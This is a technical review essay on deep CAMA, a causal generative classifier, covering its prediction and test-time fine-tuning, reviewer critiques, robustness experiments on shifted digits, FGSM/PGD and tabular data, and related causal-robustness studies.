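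*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) later tested how well four causal networks separate their internal signals. Deep CAMA scored highest, averaging 0.917 over three image datasets on a scale where 1 means full statistical independence. However, the score compares only the decoder's features for the label with a sampled value of z. It shows that style is nearly independent of the label, which p(y)p(z) already encourages, but not whether m is separate from either.

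### Prediction

To classify an image, deep CAMA goes through four steps:

1. Draw one value of m from q(m|x).
2. For each candidate label c, draw K values of z from q(z|x, c, m).
3. Compute score(c) = log Σₖ p(x|c, zₖ, m) p(c) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x, c, m).
4. Convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax.

Apart from m, this is the scoring rule of deep Bayes. The formula leaves out p(m) and q(m|x) because all the labels share one value of m, so these terms would add the same amount to every score. The result is the probability of each label, assuming this one guess at m is right.

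The random draws could cause the same problem as in deep Bayes, where noisy scores led to wrong labels on clean digits. In the NeurIPS meta-review of the deep CAMA paper, the senior reviewer asked how sensitive the result was to the sampling. If m is drawn only once, a bad draw affects every label's score, and drawing more values of z does not correct it.

### A toy example with two numbers

Replace the image with two measurements and leave out z:

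x1 = y + m + noise
x2 = m + noise

The label y is −1 or +1, equally often. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 0.3. The manipulation variable m is 0 in all the training data.

During training, x2 is pure noise, so a discriminative classifier learns to ignore it and classify by the sign of x1. This rule is right 99.96% of the time as long as m stays at 0. For the test input x = (0.5, 1.5), the rule gives +1 because x1 is positive.

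But an x2 of 1.5 is five standard deviations from its training average, which suggests that m is now about 1.5. With m = 1.5, the label −1 predicts x1 = 0.5, exactly the observed value. The label +1 predicts 2.5, which is nearly seven standard deviations too high. Inferring m therefore changes the answer from +1 to −1.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how m is treated. Fixing m at 1.5 gives odds of about 4.5 billion to 1 in favour of −1, which is too confident because x2 is a noisy measurement of m. If all values of m were equally plausible beforehand, averaging over them would be equivalent to using the difference x1 − x2, which equals y plus noise with standard deviation 0.42. The odds would then be about 67,000 to 1. Deep CAMA uses a single draw of m, which corresponds to the first calculation, so its probabilities can be overconfident even when the label is right.

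Allowing for m also reduces accuracy on unmanipulated data (m = 0). The sign of x1 − x2 gives the right label 99.1% of the time whatever the value of m, so the error rate on that data rises from about 0.04% to 0.9%.

The reversal also relied on knowing that m moves both measurements by the same amount. Training data with m = 0 cannot show this. In this example we know it from the equations, but deep CAMA has to learn it from manipulated examples or at test time.

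Without x2, only x1 = y + m + noise remains. If y = −1 and m = 2, x1 is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 0.3. If y = +1 and m = 0, x1 has the same distribution. Observing x1 therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, so any preference between them has to come from the prior probabilities of the label and of m.

Suppose p(m) is a standard normal distribution, so small manipulations are more common than large ones. For x1 = 1, summing over all values of m then gives the label +1 a probability of 86%. If every test input has m = 2, the classifier will misclassify nearly all those labeled −1.

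The same ambiguity occurs with real digits. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so if m includes rotation, the image alone cannot show which digit the writer meant. A sideways shift is easier to detect, because it leaves a wide margin on one side whatever the digit is. That margin plays the role of x2. Ness and colleagues recall a proof by Locatello and colleagues that a model cannot learn to disentangle latent factors from unlabelled data alone. Something else must favour the right separation, such as the architecture, the loss or the way the modeller divides the data. In deep CAMA, much of that help comes from information about which images are clean.

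### Fine-tuning on unlabelled test inputs

There may be infinitely many possible manipulations, so no training set can cover them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore let part of the model continue learning from the test inputs. These have no labels, so the bound has to sum over the candidates:

ELBO(x) = log Σ꜀ exp(ELBO(x, c))

This is a valid lower bound on log p(x), because each exp(ELBO(x, c)) is at most p(x, c), and the values of p(x, c) add up to p(x). Fine-tuning then maximises

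α · (average of ELBO(x, y) over training data) + (1 − α) · (average of ELBO(x) over test inputs)

The first term keeps the model accurate on the original data. In some experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the version with do(m=0) for the clean images in this term too. Fine-tuning updates only two of the model's networks.

| Network | Training on clean images | Training on manipulated images | Fine-tuning |
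|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, features from y and z | learns | learns | frozen |
| Decoder, features from m | receives only m = 0 | learns | learns |
| Decoder, merging network | learns | learns | frozen |
| Encoder for m, q(m\|x) | unused | learns | learns |
| Encoder for z, q(z\|x, y, m) | learns | learns | frozen |

This choice follows from the causal graph. If a manipulation leaves the effect of label and style on the image intact, the networks for label and style should not need to change. It is less clear whether the merging network should change, since it combines the features of all three causes. Zhang and colleagues keep it shallow and make the network for m deep, so that most of what the model learns about a manipulation can go into a part that remains adjustable. But if training used only clean images, the merging network has never received features for any value of m other than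 the clean one. Fine-tuning can then reproduce a new manipulation only if some setting of those features makes the frozen merging network produce it.

Zhang and colleagues describe their problem as intervention on individual data points, in contrast to domain adaptation, which deals with changes to a whole dataset. But fine-tuning uses a collection of inputs, and the toy example shows how much that can help. In the version without x2, suppose that every test input has m = 2, so the inputs cluster around 1 and 3. The frozen part of the model places the two labels at −1 and +1. A single input would not be enough to determine the shift, but only a shift of 2 moves both labels onto the clusters. If the network for m learns this shift while the clean training data is held at m = 0, the classifier will correctly label an input of 1 as −1.

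This depends on the test inputs sharing a manipulation and including both labels in roughly the expected proportions. If all of them had the label −1, they would form a single cluster at 1, and shifts of 0 and 2 would fit it equally well.

### Whether the causal vocabulary does any work

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much causality contributes to deep CAMA. The senior reviewer recommended the paper for publication but called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative", because do-calculus in such a simple model is no different from ordinary conditioning and the model never performs a true intervention or counterfactual inference. The first reviewer described deep CAMA as a conditional variational autoencoder (one that receives the label as an extra input) whose latent variables are split into two groups.

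The reviewers are right about the mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues themselves say that p(x, y|do(m=0)) equals p(x, y|m=0) because no arrow enters m. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives the general formula for an intervention on a variable, which conditions on the variable's direct causes and averages over them. Here m has no direct causes, so there is nothing to average over. The second rule of the do-calculus, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, gives the same result. It allows us to replace setting m with observing m if deleting m's outgoing arrows leaves it unconnected to the other variables. This condition holds because m's only arrow runs from m to x.

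In the second version of the graph, where the label causes m, conditioning on m = 0 and setting m = 0 by intervention would give different results. Suppose that 1s and 7s are equally common and that someone has shifted 90% of the 7s but only 10% of the 1s. Among the unshifted images, 1s outnumber 7s by nine to one, so the probability of a 1 conditional on m = 0 is 90%. Setting m = 0 by intervention would leave every digit unshifted, so the probability of a 1 would be 50%. Deep CAMA's graph rules out this situation by assumption.

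Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that ordinary probability can answer any causal question, provided that the modeller writes down a joint distribution over both the observed situation and the hypothetical one. Their main example is a survey of aspirin use in which headache severity confounds dose and duration. To predict the effect of an assigned dose, they assume that duration depends on dose and severity in the same way in both situations, but that dose no longer depends on severity in the hypothetical one. They treat the symbol *do* as useful but optional shorthand. The prediction still requires the assumption about what stays the same, which the survey data cannot provide.

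Deep CAMA makes the same kind of assumption, that p(x|y, z, m) is the same in training and under attack while m changes. This assumption doesn't depend on the paper's use of the do-operator. The meta-review also slightly overstates its point about counterfactuals, since Zhang and colleagues do redraw shifted digits with m reset to 0, though they don't use this step in classification.

Zhang and colleagues give two arguments for the causal view. The first is that the graph defines which attacks are valid. This argument is strong, because the definition depends on what would change under an intervention, which cannot be determined from a correlation between the label and position. The second is that the graph determines which weights to update at test time. A reviewer who had reservations about the experiments called the fine-tuning novel, but an engineer might also choose to freeze the label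 and style networks without a causal graph. The first reviewer recommended applying the same fine-tuning to ordinary conditional autoencoders to test whether the split into z and m helps. The graph determines much more of the model in the version for tabular data, because the label's causes and effects enter that model separately.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, only the full mechanism, p(x|y, z, m), stays fixed, but they loosely describe p(x|y) and p(x|z) as invariant. In the toy example, the average of x1 for the label +1 is 1 in training and 2.5 when m is 1.5, so p(x1|y) changes.

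Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, call deep CAMA's adaptation inconsistent with causal invariance. In their own model, CSG, the mechanisms stay fixed across domains and only the distribution of the latent factors changes. Deep CAMA's fine-tuning instead changes part of the decoder, which models the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues would reply that the model's initial estimate of the effect of m is bound to be incomplete because training covers so few manipulations, and that fine-tuning corrects this estimate while the real mechanism stays the same. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that the classifier does not benefit from the real mechanism's invariance until the model has learned that mechanism.

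### What independence between y and m gives up

Treating the label y and m as independent does not address correlations already in the clean data, such as cows appearing mostly on green pasture. If all the training photographs count as clean, m is always 0, so only y and z can account for the backgrounds. Since the model makes z independent of y, only y can account for cows appearing mostly on grass. The decoder therefore learns to generate grass when the label is "cow", and the classifier treats grass as evidence for a cow, as any other generative classifier would. CSG allows factors such as the animal and its background to be correlated.

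The assumption also excludes many deliberate attacks. The argument that do(m) cuts the arrow from y to m works if someone sets m without regard to the label, but an attacker often looks at the label first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define interventions broadly enough to include this case, in which the attacker replaces the old arrows into m with new ones. In the toy example without x2, an attacker could set m = 2 whenever the label is −1 and m = 0 whenever it is +1. All the inputs would then cluster around 1, and no classifier could do better than chance.

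*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Kun Zhang, one of deep CAMA's designers, presents a causal graph for attacks of this sort. The perturbation has three causes: the natural image, its label and the weights of the network under attack. Removing the arrow from the weights gives an attack by someone who cannot see inside the model. Removing the arrow from the image gives a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the network on many inputs. In deep CAMA, m has none of these three causes, an assumption that fits a camera knocked out of position much better than it fits gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

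Zhang, Zhang and Li first treat adversarial perturbations as a special type of intervention on the manipulation variable m. They later warn that FGSM and PGD may not be valid attacks by their definition, because a change that depends on the label y might alter the true class. In their conclusion, they say their design excludes gradient-based attacks, and they leave these attacks and class-dependent manipulations to future work.

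An attacker who can change individual measurements may find it easier to fool a classifier that corrects for m. In the toy example with both measurements, a typical unmanipulated input with the label +1 is x = (1, 0). An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.6 can lower x1 and raise x2 to get (0.4, 0.6). The simple rule still gives +1 because x1 is positive, but the rule based on x1 − x2 gives −1 because the higher x2 looks like evidence of a manipulation that never took place. Fooling the simple rule on this input takes a change of more than 1 to x1, whereas fooling the rule that corrects for m takes only a little more than 0.5 on each number.

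## What deep CAMA's image tests showed

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested deep CAMA on shifted digits and on images altered by FGSM and PGD attacks. The shifts fit the model's causal graph, but the attacks do not, because they depend on the label and on the network under attack. Deep CAMA did better than an ordinary network in both tests. Most of its advantage on shifted digits came from fine-tuning, and the researchers describe no attack designed to account for fine-tuning.

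### Shifted digits

Zhang, Zhang and Li first trained an ordinary network with four fully connected hidden layers on MNIST and tested it on digits shifted vertically or horizontally. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set made the network worse on horizontal shifts than training without any shifts, and adding horizontally shifted digits likewise made it worse on vertical shifts.

A wider network had the same problem. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it should cope better with movement. Training it on vertical shifts still hurt it on horizontal ones, though training on horizontal shifts made little difference to vertical ones. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Zhang and colleagues guessed that an ordinary network trained on both kinds of shift would handle both, and wanted deep CAMA compared with it. That would be a fair test if the designer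 knew which manipulations to expect, but deep CAMA is meant for manipulations absent from the training set.

Trained only on clean digits, deep CAMA did slightly better than the ordinary network on shifted ones, but the researchers wrote in their appendix that they did not intend to claim superior robustness without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same kind of shift clearly improved its performance, as did fine-tuning on a mixture of both kinds.

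Fine-tuning deep CAMA on vertical shifts left its accuracy on horizontal shifts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the reverse test as generalisation to unseen shifts, but they say that both tests support the same conclusion. The results are therefore best read as showing that adapting to one shift does not damage performance on another. Even so, deep CAMA did better than the ordinary networks.

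In most of the shift tests, the model learned from half of the shifted test images. But 1% of the test images was enough, or about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. The model would probably need more if the images in a stream were altered in many different ways instead of sharing a manipulation.

The researchers also trained deep CAMA on a mixture of clean digits and digits shifted in one direction, with a shift range of 0.5. Even before fine-tuning, it classified digits shifted in that direction much more accurately, and it kept its accuracy on digits shifted in the other direction, where ordinary networks had lost some. When the researchers redrew shifted digits with the variable m set to 0, the digits moved back to the centre and kept their identity. These results are the best evidence from the image tests that m works as intended.

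The results from clean training provide much less evidence about m, because m stays at 0 throughout that training. Any robustness the model has before fine-tuning must come from the rest of it, which is an ordinary generative classifier with a label and a style variable.

### FGSM and PGD

On MNIST, the researchers attacked a deep CAMA trained on clean digits, using FGSM and PGD with ε up to 0.5. It was considerably more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks. Fine-tuning on the attacked images added another 20 to 40 percentage points and left accuracy on clean digits unchanged.

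The grey-image check from the deep Bayes tests applies here too. At ε = 0.5, no classifier, fine-tuned or not, can exceed about 10% accuracy against the best attack. If the gain of 20 points or more held at that ε, the attack was too weak.

For natural images, deep CAMA was tested on the same CIFAR-10 planes and frogs as deep Bayes, with ε from 0.01 to 0.2. It again did better under attack than a convolutional network. Fine-tuning added only 5 to 8 points, and it failed against PGD at ε = 0.2. Deep CAMA's training set included images with added Gaussian noise, and Zhang and colleagues mention no such addition for the convolutional network. Training on noisy images might by itself help a model withstand small perturbations.

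The larger problem is that the researchers describe no attack that takes into account how fine-tuning will change the model's weights. They measured accuracy on the adversarial images before and after fine-tuning, so the later figures appear to show how well an updated model handles attacks designed for the earlier version. An attacker who knew about the defence would simulate the fine-tuning and look for images that still fooled the model afterwards. In the MNIST attack tests, the model also learned from all of the attacked images, whereas a deployed system might have to classify the first one before it had seen any others.

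Later work supports this concern. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-examined nine defences that adjust themselves at test time, using attacks that took the adjustment into account. None was significantly better than a static defence, and some made the underlying model both weaker and slower. Deep CAMA was not among the nine, but it uses the same noisy scoring rule as deep Bayes, which had failed a separate re-evaluation. Deep CAMA would probably also prove less robust if re-evaluated this way, but the size of the drop can't be inferred from another model's results.

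Fine-tuning also gives an attacker a new way to cause errors. In the toy example with one measurement, suppose an attacker supplies most of the test inputs and places them near 1 and 3. The model learns that m is usually 2. It then classifies an unaltered input of 1 as label −1 with m = 2, although the input came from label +1 with m = 0.

Since Zhang and colleagues concede that their design excludes gradient-based attacks, the causal argument is no reason to expect either good or bad results on FGSM and PGD. Fine-tuning may have helped because perturbations made by the same method at the same strength look alike, so m could learn their general texture. If so, an attacker could try to evade the defense by varying that texture.

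### Weak baselines and low clean accuracy

The reviewers' main complaint about the experiments was that the ordinary network was too easy to beat. The senior NeurIPS reviewer listed several existing defences that Zhang and colleagues should have included in the comparison, and another reviewer thought deep CAMA still performed far below the best defences of the time under attack.

In response to the reviews, Zhang and colleagues added two other classifiers with latent variables, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) and a deep variational information bottleneck (DVIB). The DVIB trains an encoder to discard whatever does not help to predict the label. Both did much worse than deep CAMA under PGD but came close to it on vertical shifts. The first reviewer called the shift results "very tight".

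Giving both rivals the same fine-tuning, as this reviewer suggested, would have been more useful than testing another defence on the list. Deep CAMA clearly beats its rivals on shifts only after it has learned from shifted test images, and they had no chance to do the same. Zhang and colleagues classify both rivals as discriminative, so the PGD comparison mostly repeats the earlier finding that generative classifiers do better against standard attacks. To isolate the value of splitting the latent variable into z and m, the researchers would have needed to test a generative classifier with only one latent variable.

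Deep CAMA's other weakness is its accuracy on unaltered images. It classified 88.85% of images of planes and frogs correctly, compared with 95.60% for the convolutional network, so it made about two and a half times as many mistakes. The researchers chose this two-class task because fully generative classifiers based on variational autoencoders were less than 50% accurate when classifying images across all ten classes of CIFAR-10.

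The senior reviewer suspected that deep CAMA's low accuracy might explain its robustness, since models may become more fragile as they become more accurate. In the extreme case, a program that always answers "frog" scores 50% on planes and frogs under any attack, which is better than an accurate network whose score the attack has reduced to zero. Deep CAMA is far better than that program, but the example shows why accuracy under attack should be reported together with accuracy on clean images.

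The ten-class figure is harder to excuse. The model's accuracy was below 50% even on unaltered photographs, which left almost no room to improve on the 45.8% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had already reached under PGD. The senior reviewer remarked that an adversary would not have to do anything against a model this inaccurate.

### Does separating the signals make a network robust?

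Ness and colleagues offered an independent test in 2023. They compared four networks that try to separate a causal signal, which should determine the label, from a confounder signal, such as background or lighting:

- CAMA, which they rebuilt from the published description and ran without fine-tuning. Its manipulated training images were shifted sideways by a fifth of their width.
- CaaM, which uses an attention mask to pick out the causal features and treats the complement of the mask as the confounder. Its designers built it to recognise objects in unusual surroundings.
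- CausalAdv, which splits a network's internal features with two projections at right angles to each other and trains on PGD attacks.
- DICE, which finds confounder pixels from the gradient of a reference classifier, mixes them into other images, and also trains on PGD attacks.

They ran seven attacks on each network: four versions of PGD, one of FGSM and two of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that makes the network mislabel it. The table gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy under the seven attacks.

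| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 95.6% → 81.8% | 35.1% → 23.3% | 15.2% → 9.2% |
| CaaM | 99.6% → 18.3% | 83.6% → 4.5% | 54.7% → 1.7% |
| CausalAdv | 99.3% → 97.4% | 80.5% → 45.4% | 52.4% → 23.7% |
| DICE | 99.1% → 97.0% | 79.3% → 39.7% | 52.1% → 22.3% |

Under attack, CAMA lost a smaller share of its accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets than any other model, which surprised Ness and colleagues because it had never trained on attacks. But CausalAdv and DICE were more accurate under attack than CAMA was on clean images, so either would be a better choice for classifying photographs.

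The researchers measured separation with distance correlation, which is zero only when two signals are statistically independent. Under attack, networks with better-separated signals lost fewer points of accuracy (r = −0.820, p = 0.001) and a smaller share of their accuracy (r = −0.720, p = 0.008). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal disentanglement helps robustness.

The evidence looks weaker when we measure the networks' accuracy under attack instead of how much accuracy they lost. Separation did not correlate significantly with accuracy under attack (r = 0.429). This is partly because CAMA had the highest separation scores but was only 15.2% accurate on CIFAR-100 before any attack, so it could lose at most 15.2 points.

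The correlation also depends heavily on CaaM, which had the lowest average separation and collapsed on all three datasets. Without it, the published figures for the other nine pairs of model and dataset give a correlation of only −0.48 between separation and points lost, too weak to be significant in so small a sample. CausalAdv and DICE were trained on attacks and CaaM was not, which is a more obvious difference than separation. Four designs are too few to tell which difference explains the results, and Ness and colleagues say that it is hard to draw definite conclusions from four models and three fairly simple datasets.

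One of their training runs gives a hint against a simple causal link between separation and robustness. After a certain point in training DICE on CIFAR-100, separation rose while accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack fell. They suggest overfitting as the reason.

Networks whose causal signal was more closely related to the input were more accurate, both on clean images (r = 0.741) and under attack (r = 0.638). Networks whose confounder signal held more pixel-level detail were less accurate under attack (r = −0.725). But for CAMA, the "confounder" was again the style variable z, so we can learn little about m from any of these correlations.

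### Measuring dependence on a nuisance factor directly

Separation inside a network is only indirect evidence of what its predictions depend on. A more direct test is to change the nuisance factor, keep everything else fixed and check whether the prediction changes. This is easy with digits, because a few lines of code can shift an image, but when the nuisance factor is a patient's sex, nobody can take a second X-ray of the same patient with only that changed.

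Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, use a causal image generator to fill that gap. Their graph has arrows from sex, age, race, lung size and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) into a chest X-ray. For each patient, the generator infers the individual features that the graph leaves unexplained, changes sex and age, and redraws the X-ray with those individual features intact. Two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90 give 16 versions of each image. The classifier under test can be any model, and its marginalised prediction is the average over the versions:

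p̄ = (1/16) Σₐ g(x̃(a))

Here g is the classifier's probability of disease and x̃(a) is the X-ray redrawn with the combination a of sex and age.

They report several measures because averaging a classifier's predictions over the versions of an image can hide how much those predictions differ. Suppose a patient has the disease, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 in the male versions and 0.1 in the female ones. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a logarithmic loss of 0.69. Averaging the losses of the individual versions instead gives 1.20, and the worst version has a loss of 2.30. The flip rate, which is the share of versions that fall on the other side of the decision threshold from the original image, is 50%. A hospital could compute the flip rate and the variance of the predictions on unlabelled X-rays, because neither requires a diagnosis.

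Ibrahim and colleagues tested the measures on classifiers they had deliberately biased. Some added a fixed amount to the score of every female patient. Others had trained on data in which sex or age was correlated with the disease. Each kind of bias came in three strengths, which gave nine increases in bias, including those from the unbiased classifier to the weakest strength. On CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the ordinary test loss rose with an average of 6.33 of the nine increases, while the loss averaged over the redrawn versions rose with 8.66. For example, when the amount added for female patients doubled from 0.5 to 1, the ordinary loss fell slightly, from 0.445 to 0.443, but the loss over redrawn versions rose from 0.724 to 0.771.

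The advantage was smaller on MIMIC-CXR, another large collection, where the ordinary loss rose on 7 of the 9 steps and the new measures rose on between 7 and 8.33. The researchers had also planted the biases themselves, in the same two attributes that the generator was changing. A classifier that relied on something missing from the graph, such as the make of the scanner, could pass the test. A classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations could also pass, because the worst of 16 plausible X-rays is much less challenging than the worst image an attacker can find.

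The accuracy of these measures depends on the generator. If it blurs the fluid around the lungs whenever it changes a patient's sex, any resulting change in diagnosis will register as dependence on sex. Even the classifier with no planted bias had a flip rate of 14.3% when trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, and the flip rate alone cannot separate real dependence on age and sex from faults in the redrawn images. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend validating the generator and continuing to test classifiers on real data from other sources.

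## Deep CAMA for tables: parents, children and co-parents of the label

Zhang and colleagues designed a second version of deep CAMA for tables of measurements, which often have separate columns for the label's causes and its effects. A modeller can therefore give each column its own place in the causal graph, whereas in a photograph the label and every nuisance factor act on the same pixels. The graph affects the prediction rule much more than it does in the image model, so a mistake in the graph can also harm predictions more.

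### The roles in a medical example

*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) illustrates the roles with lung cancer as the label. Smoking and genetics are its parents because they help cause the disease. Coughing and fatigue are its children. Allergy is a co-parent because it also causes coughing. An allergy by itself is no evidence of cancer, but a cough suggests cancer more strongly when the patient has no allergy to explain it.

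The label's parents, children and co-parents make up its Markov blanket. Once we know their values, no other variable in the network adds information about the label. Yu and colleagues therefore call the Markov blanket the theoretically optimal set of features for classification. This is true as long as the data come from the same distribution.

In the tabular deep CAMA, a stands for the parents, c for the co-parents and x for the children only, not for the whole input as in the image version. The model has the factorisation

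p(x, y, z, m, a, c) = p(a) p(c) p(z) p(m) p(y|a) p(x|y, c, z, m)

One network models p(y|a), the probability of the disease given its risk factors. The decoder models the symptoms given the disease, the co-parents and two latent variables, z and m. As before, z stands for causes that nobody can manipulate and m for manipulations, which here act directly on the symptoms. The encoder estimates m from the symptoms alone, then z from all the columns, the candidate label and m.

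Zhang and colleagues count a change as a valid manipulation if it acts on the children or co-parents of the label. A cough suppressant acts on a child, and a bad pollen season acts on a co-parent. As in the image version, changing a cause of the label doesn't qualify, because someone who never starts smoking may never get the disease.

Bayes' rule then gives the prediction:

p(y|a, x, c) = p(y|a) p(x|y, c) / Σ p(y′|a) p(x|y′, c), summing over the candidate labels y′.

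Here p(x|y, c) averages over z and m. The factors p(a) and p(c) are the same for every label and cancel, so the rule does not depend on how common allergies are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that has learned p(x|y, c) perfectly is perfectly robust to changes in the co-parents. They argue that a discriminative network takes a, x and c as a single input and so fails to use the invariant mechanism.

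### A discriminative classifier can learn the same rule

A small example shows how much of this advantage is real. Suppose that y is 0 or 1, equally often, that the table has no columns for parents, and that

x = 2y + c + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. Under label 0, x should be close to c, and under label 1 it should be close to c + 2. Comparing the two normal densities gives the log-odds of label 1:

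[(x − c)² − (x − c − 2)²] / (2 × 0.25) = 8(x − c) − 8

Suppose c was close to 0 throughout training and has since risen to 5. For a new row with x = 5.2, the log-odds are 8 × 0.2 − 8 = −6.4, or about 600 to 1 in favour of label 0. The rule still works after the shift, although x is far above anything in the training data.

But logistic regression also computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of x and c plus a constant. With enough data it would learn the same rule, with weights 8 and −8 and constant −8. As in the shape-and-background example, both kinds of training have the same target probabilities, so if a shift in c doesn't change the Bayes formula, it doesn't change the ideal discriminative classifier either.

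*Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) makes the equivalent point about parents. When risk factors become more or less common but the disease behaves as before, a change known as covariate shift, the probability of disease given risk factors and symptoms stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that if the model can represent the true rule, then for a large class of problems ordinary maximum likelihood training on the original data is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor.

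The advantage Zhang and colleagues report must therefore come from limited data and how the models extrapolate. Suppose logistic regression learns a weight of −7 for c instead of −8. While c stays between −1 and 1, the error changes the log-odds by at most 1, which rarely matters. At c = 10, the error adds 10, so a typical row with label 0 gets log-odds of +2 instead of −8.

A generative model can make the same kind of mistake. If its decoder learns that x rises by 0.9 for each unit of c, then at c = 10 it predicts x = 9 under label 0 and x = 11 under label 1. A typical row with label 0 has x = 10, halfway between the two predictions. The graph does make the learning problem smaller, because the model doesn't have to learn from the data that c affects x and has no direct connection with y. With a few hundred rows, that could help a good deal.

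Neither classifier is robust to a direct change to x. Adding 1 to x in the row above raises the log-odds from −6.4 to 1.6, which is odds of about 5 to 1 for the wrong label. The change alters p(x|y, c) itself, so more training data from before the change would not help. Deep CAMA has to detect the change through m.

### When the co-parent is correlated with the label

In one situation, the causal rule beats a discriminative classifier even with unlimited data. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a hospital that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, so aspirin is a co-parent. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, and the hospital has no record of who smokes. In its data, aspirin use is therefore a sign of smoking and hence of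 cancer.

A discriminative classifier learns to use that sign, which fails in a hospital with a different prescription policy. Leaving out columns doesn't solve the problem either: in this graph, the only stable choice is to use no columns at all. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict as if someone had set the aspirin use by intervention, which gives

p(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ p(cancer) p(pain | cancer, aspirin)

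This is deep CAMA's rule for a table without parents, and it can change the predicted label. In the numerical example, suppose that c averages 2 under label 1 and 0 under label 0 in training, with a standard deviation of 1. The value of c is then itself evidence about the label and adds 2c − 2 to the log-odds. For c = 5 and x = 5.2, the discriminative classifier's log-odds are −6.4 + 8 = 1.6, so it picks label 1. If a new policy breaks the link between c and the label, the correct log-odds are again −6.4, which favors label 0.

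While the old policy lasts, however, 1.6 is the right figure and the causal rule discards useful evidence. Subbaswamy and colleagues found this trade-off in simulations of the aspirin graph with continuous variables. Ordinary regression was the most accurate method near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly as conditions moved away from them. The error of their own method stayed stable.

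Deep CAMA could offer the same protection, because it learns p(y|a) and p(x|y, c) as separate factors. But in the data used to test it, the co-parents were independent of the label, so the results cannot show this benefit.

### The synthetic experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote that no real dataset came with a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 rows of synthetic data, with 450 for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. The label had five classes, ten children, five co-parents and one five-dimensional parent. They drew the parent and co-parents from normal distributions, computed the label from a quadratic function of the parent plus noise, and computed the children from quadratic functions of the label and co-parents plus noise.

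The discriminative network received all 20 numbers as input. It had three hidden layers of 64, 16 and 32 units, and training randomly switched off half the units in the last layer. Based on the published layer sizes, it had about 3,000 weights, while deep CAMA's networks had more than 3 million. A model that large can easily overfit 450 rows, so size alone doesn't explain deep CAMA's success. Still, the two models differ in much more than the causal graph. The researchers also tried a wider discriminative network in the image tests, but they describe no such check for the tables.

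They ran three kinds of test:

- **Shifted co-parents.** The researchers moved the co-parents up or down and let the children respond through the unchanged mechanism. The discriminative network's accuracy fell drastically as the shift grew, while deep CAMA's held up much better.
- **Shifted children.** They moved the children directly, as might happen if a new clinic used the pain scale differently. Deep CAMA had trained only on clean data but was again much more robust, and fine-tuning on unlabelled test rows improved it further without reducing its clean accuracy.
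- **FGSM and PGD attacks.** The attacker could alter the children and co-parents but not the parents. Deep CAMA did better than the discriminative network, and fine-tuning helped here too.

The co-parent result is a finding about small samples. Both classifiers could in principle have learned a rule that still works after the shift, and with 450 rows deep CAMA came closer to it. The true relationships were also curved, which makes extrapolation hard for any network trained on only a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues report only one sample size, so it is unclear whether the gap would close with 5,000 or 50,000 rows.

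The paper also reports the co-parent test only without fine-tuning, which could make the classifier less accurate when c changes. The encoder estimates m from the children alone, so it cannot distinguish a shift caused by a manipulation from one caused by a change in c. In the numerical example, take a row with label 1, c = 5 and x = 7. An encoder that has learned to recognise upward shifts might infer m = 5. The decoder then counts the shift twice, once through c and once through m, and predicts that x will be 10 under label 0 and 12 under label 1. The observed 7 is closer to 10, so the classifier wrongly picks label 0. Giving the encoder c as well as x would remove this ambiguity.

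An intervention on a co-parent also changes the children, as pollen makes people cough, but the FGSM and PGD attacks alter the numbers in the table directly. An attacker can therefore lower the recorded c while leaving x unchanged or even raising it, which breaks the relation p(x|y, c) that the rule depends on. In the numerical example, raising x by 0.5 and lowering c by 0.5 shifts the log-odds by 8 toward the wrong label, enough to turn odds of 600 to 1 for the right label into 5 to 1 for the wrong one. Even a classifier that uses the exact true mechanism is vulnerable to this, so deep CAMA's lead under attack does not follow from the argument about co-parents.

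### What happens when the graph is wrong

All these results assume that the modeller has assigned every column to its correct role. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by first misassigning some of the children as co-parents in deep CAMA. They then swapped children with co-parents, a more serious error because each swap put two columns in the wrong role.

Performance fell in both experiments. With one swapped pair, deep CAMA remained competitive with the correctly specified version, but with more swaps it became significantly less robust. It still did better than the discriminative network as long as the errors were not too severe. The discriminative network needs no graph, so this kind of error cannot affect it.

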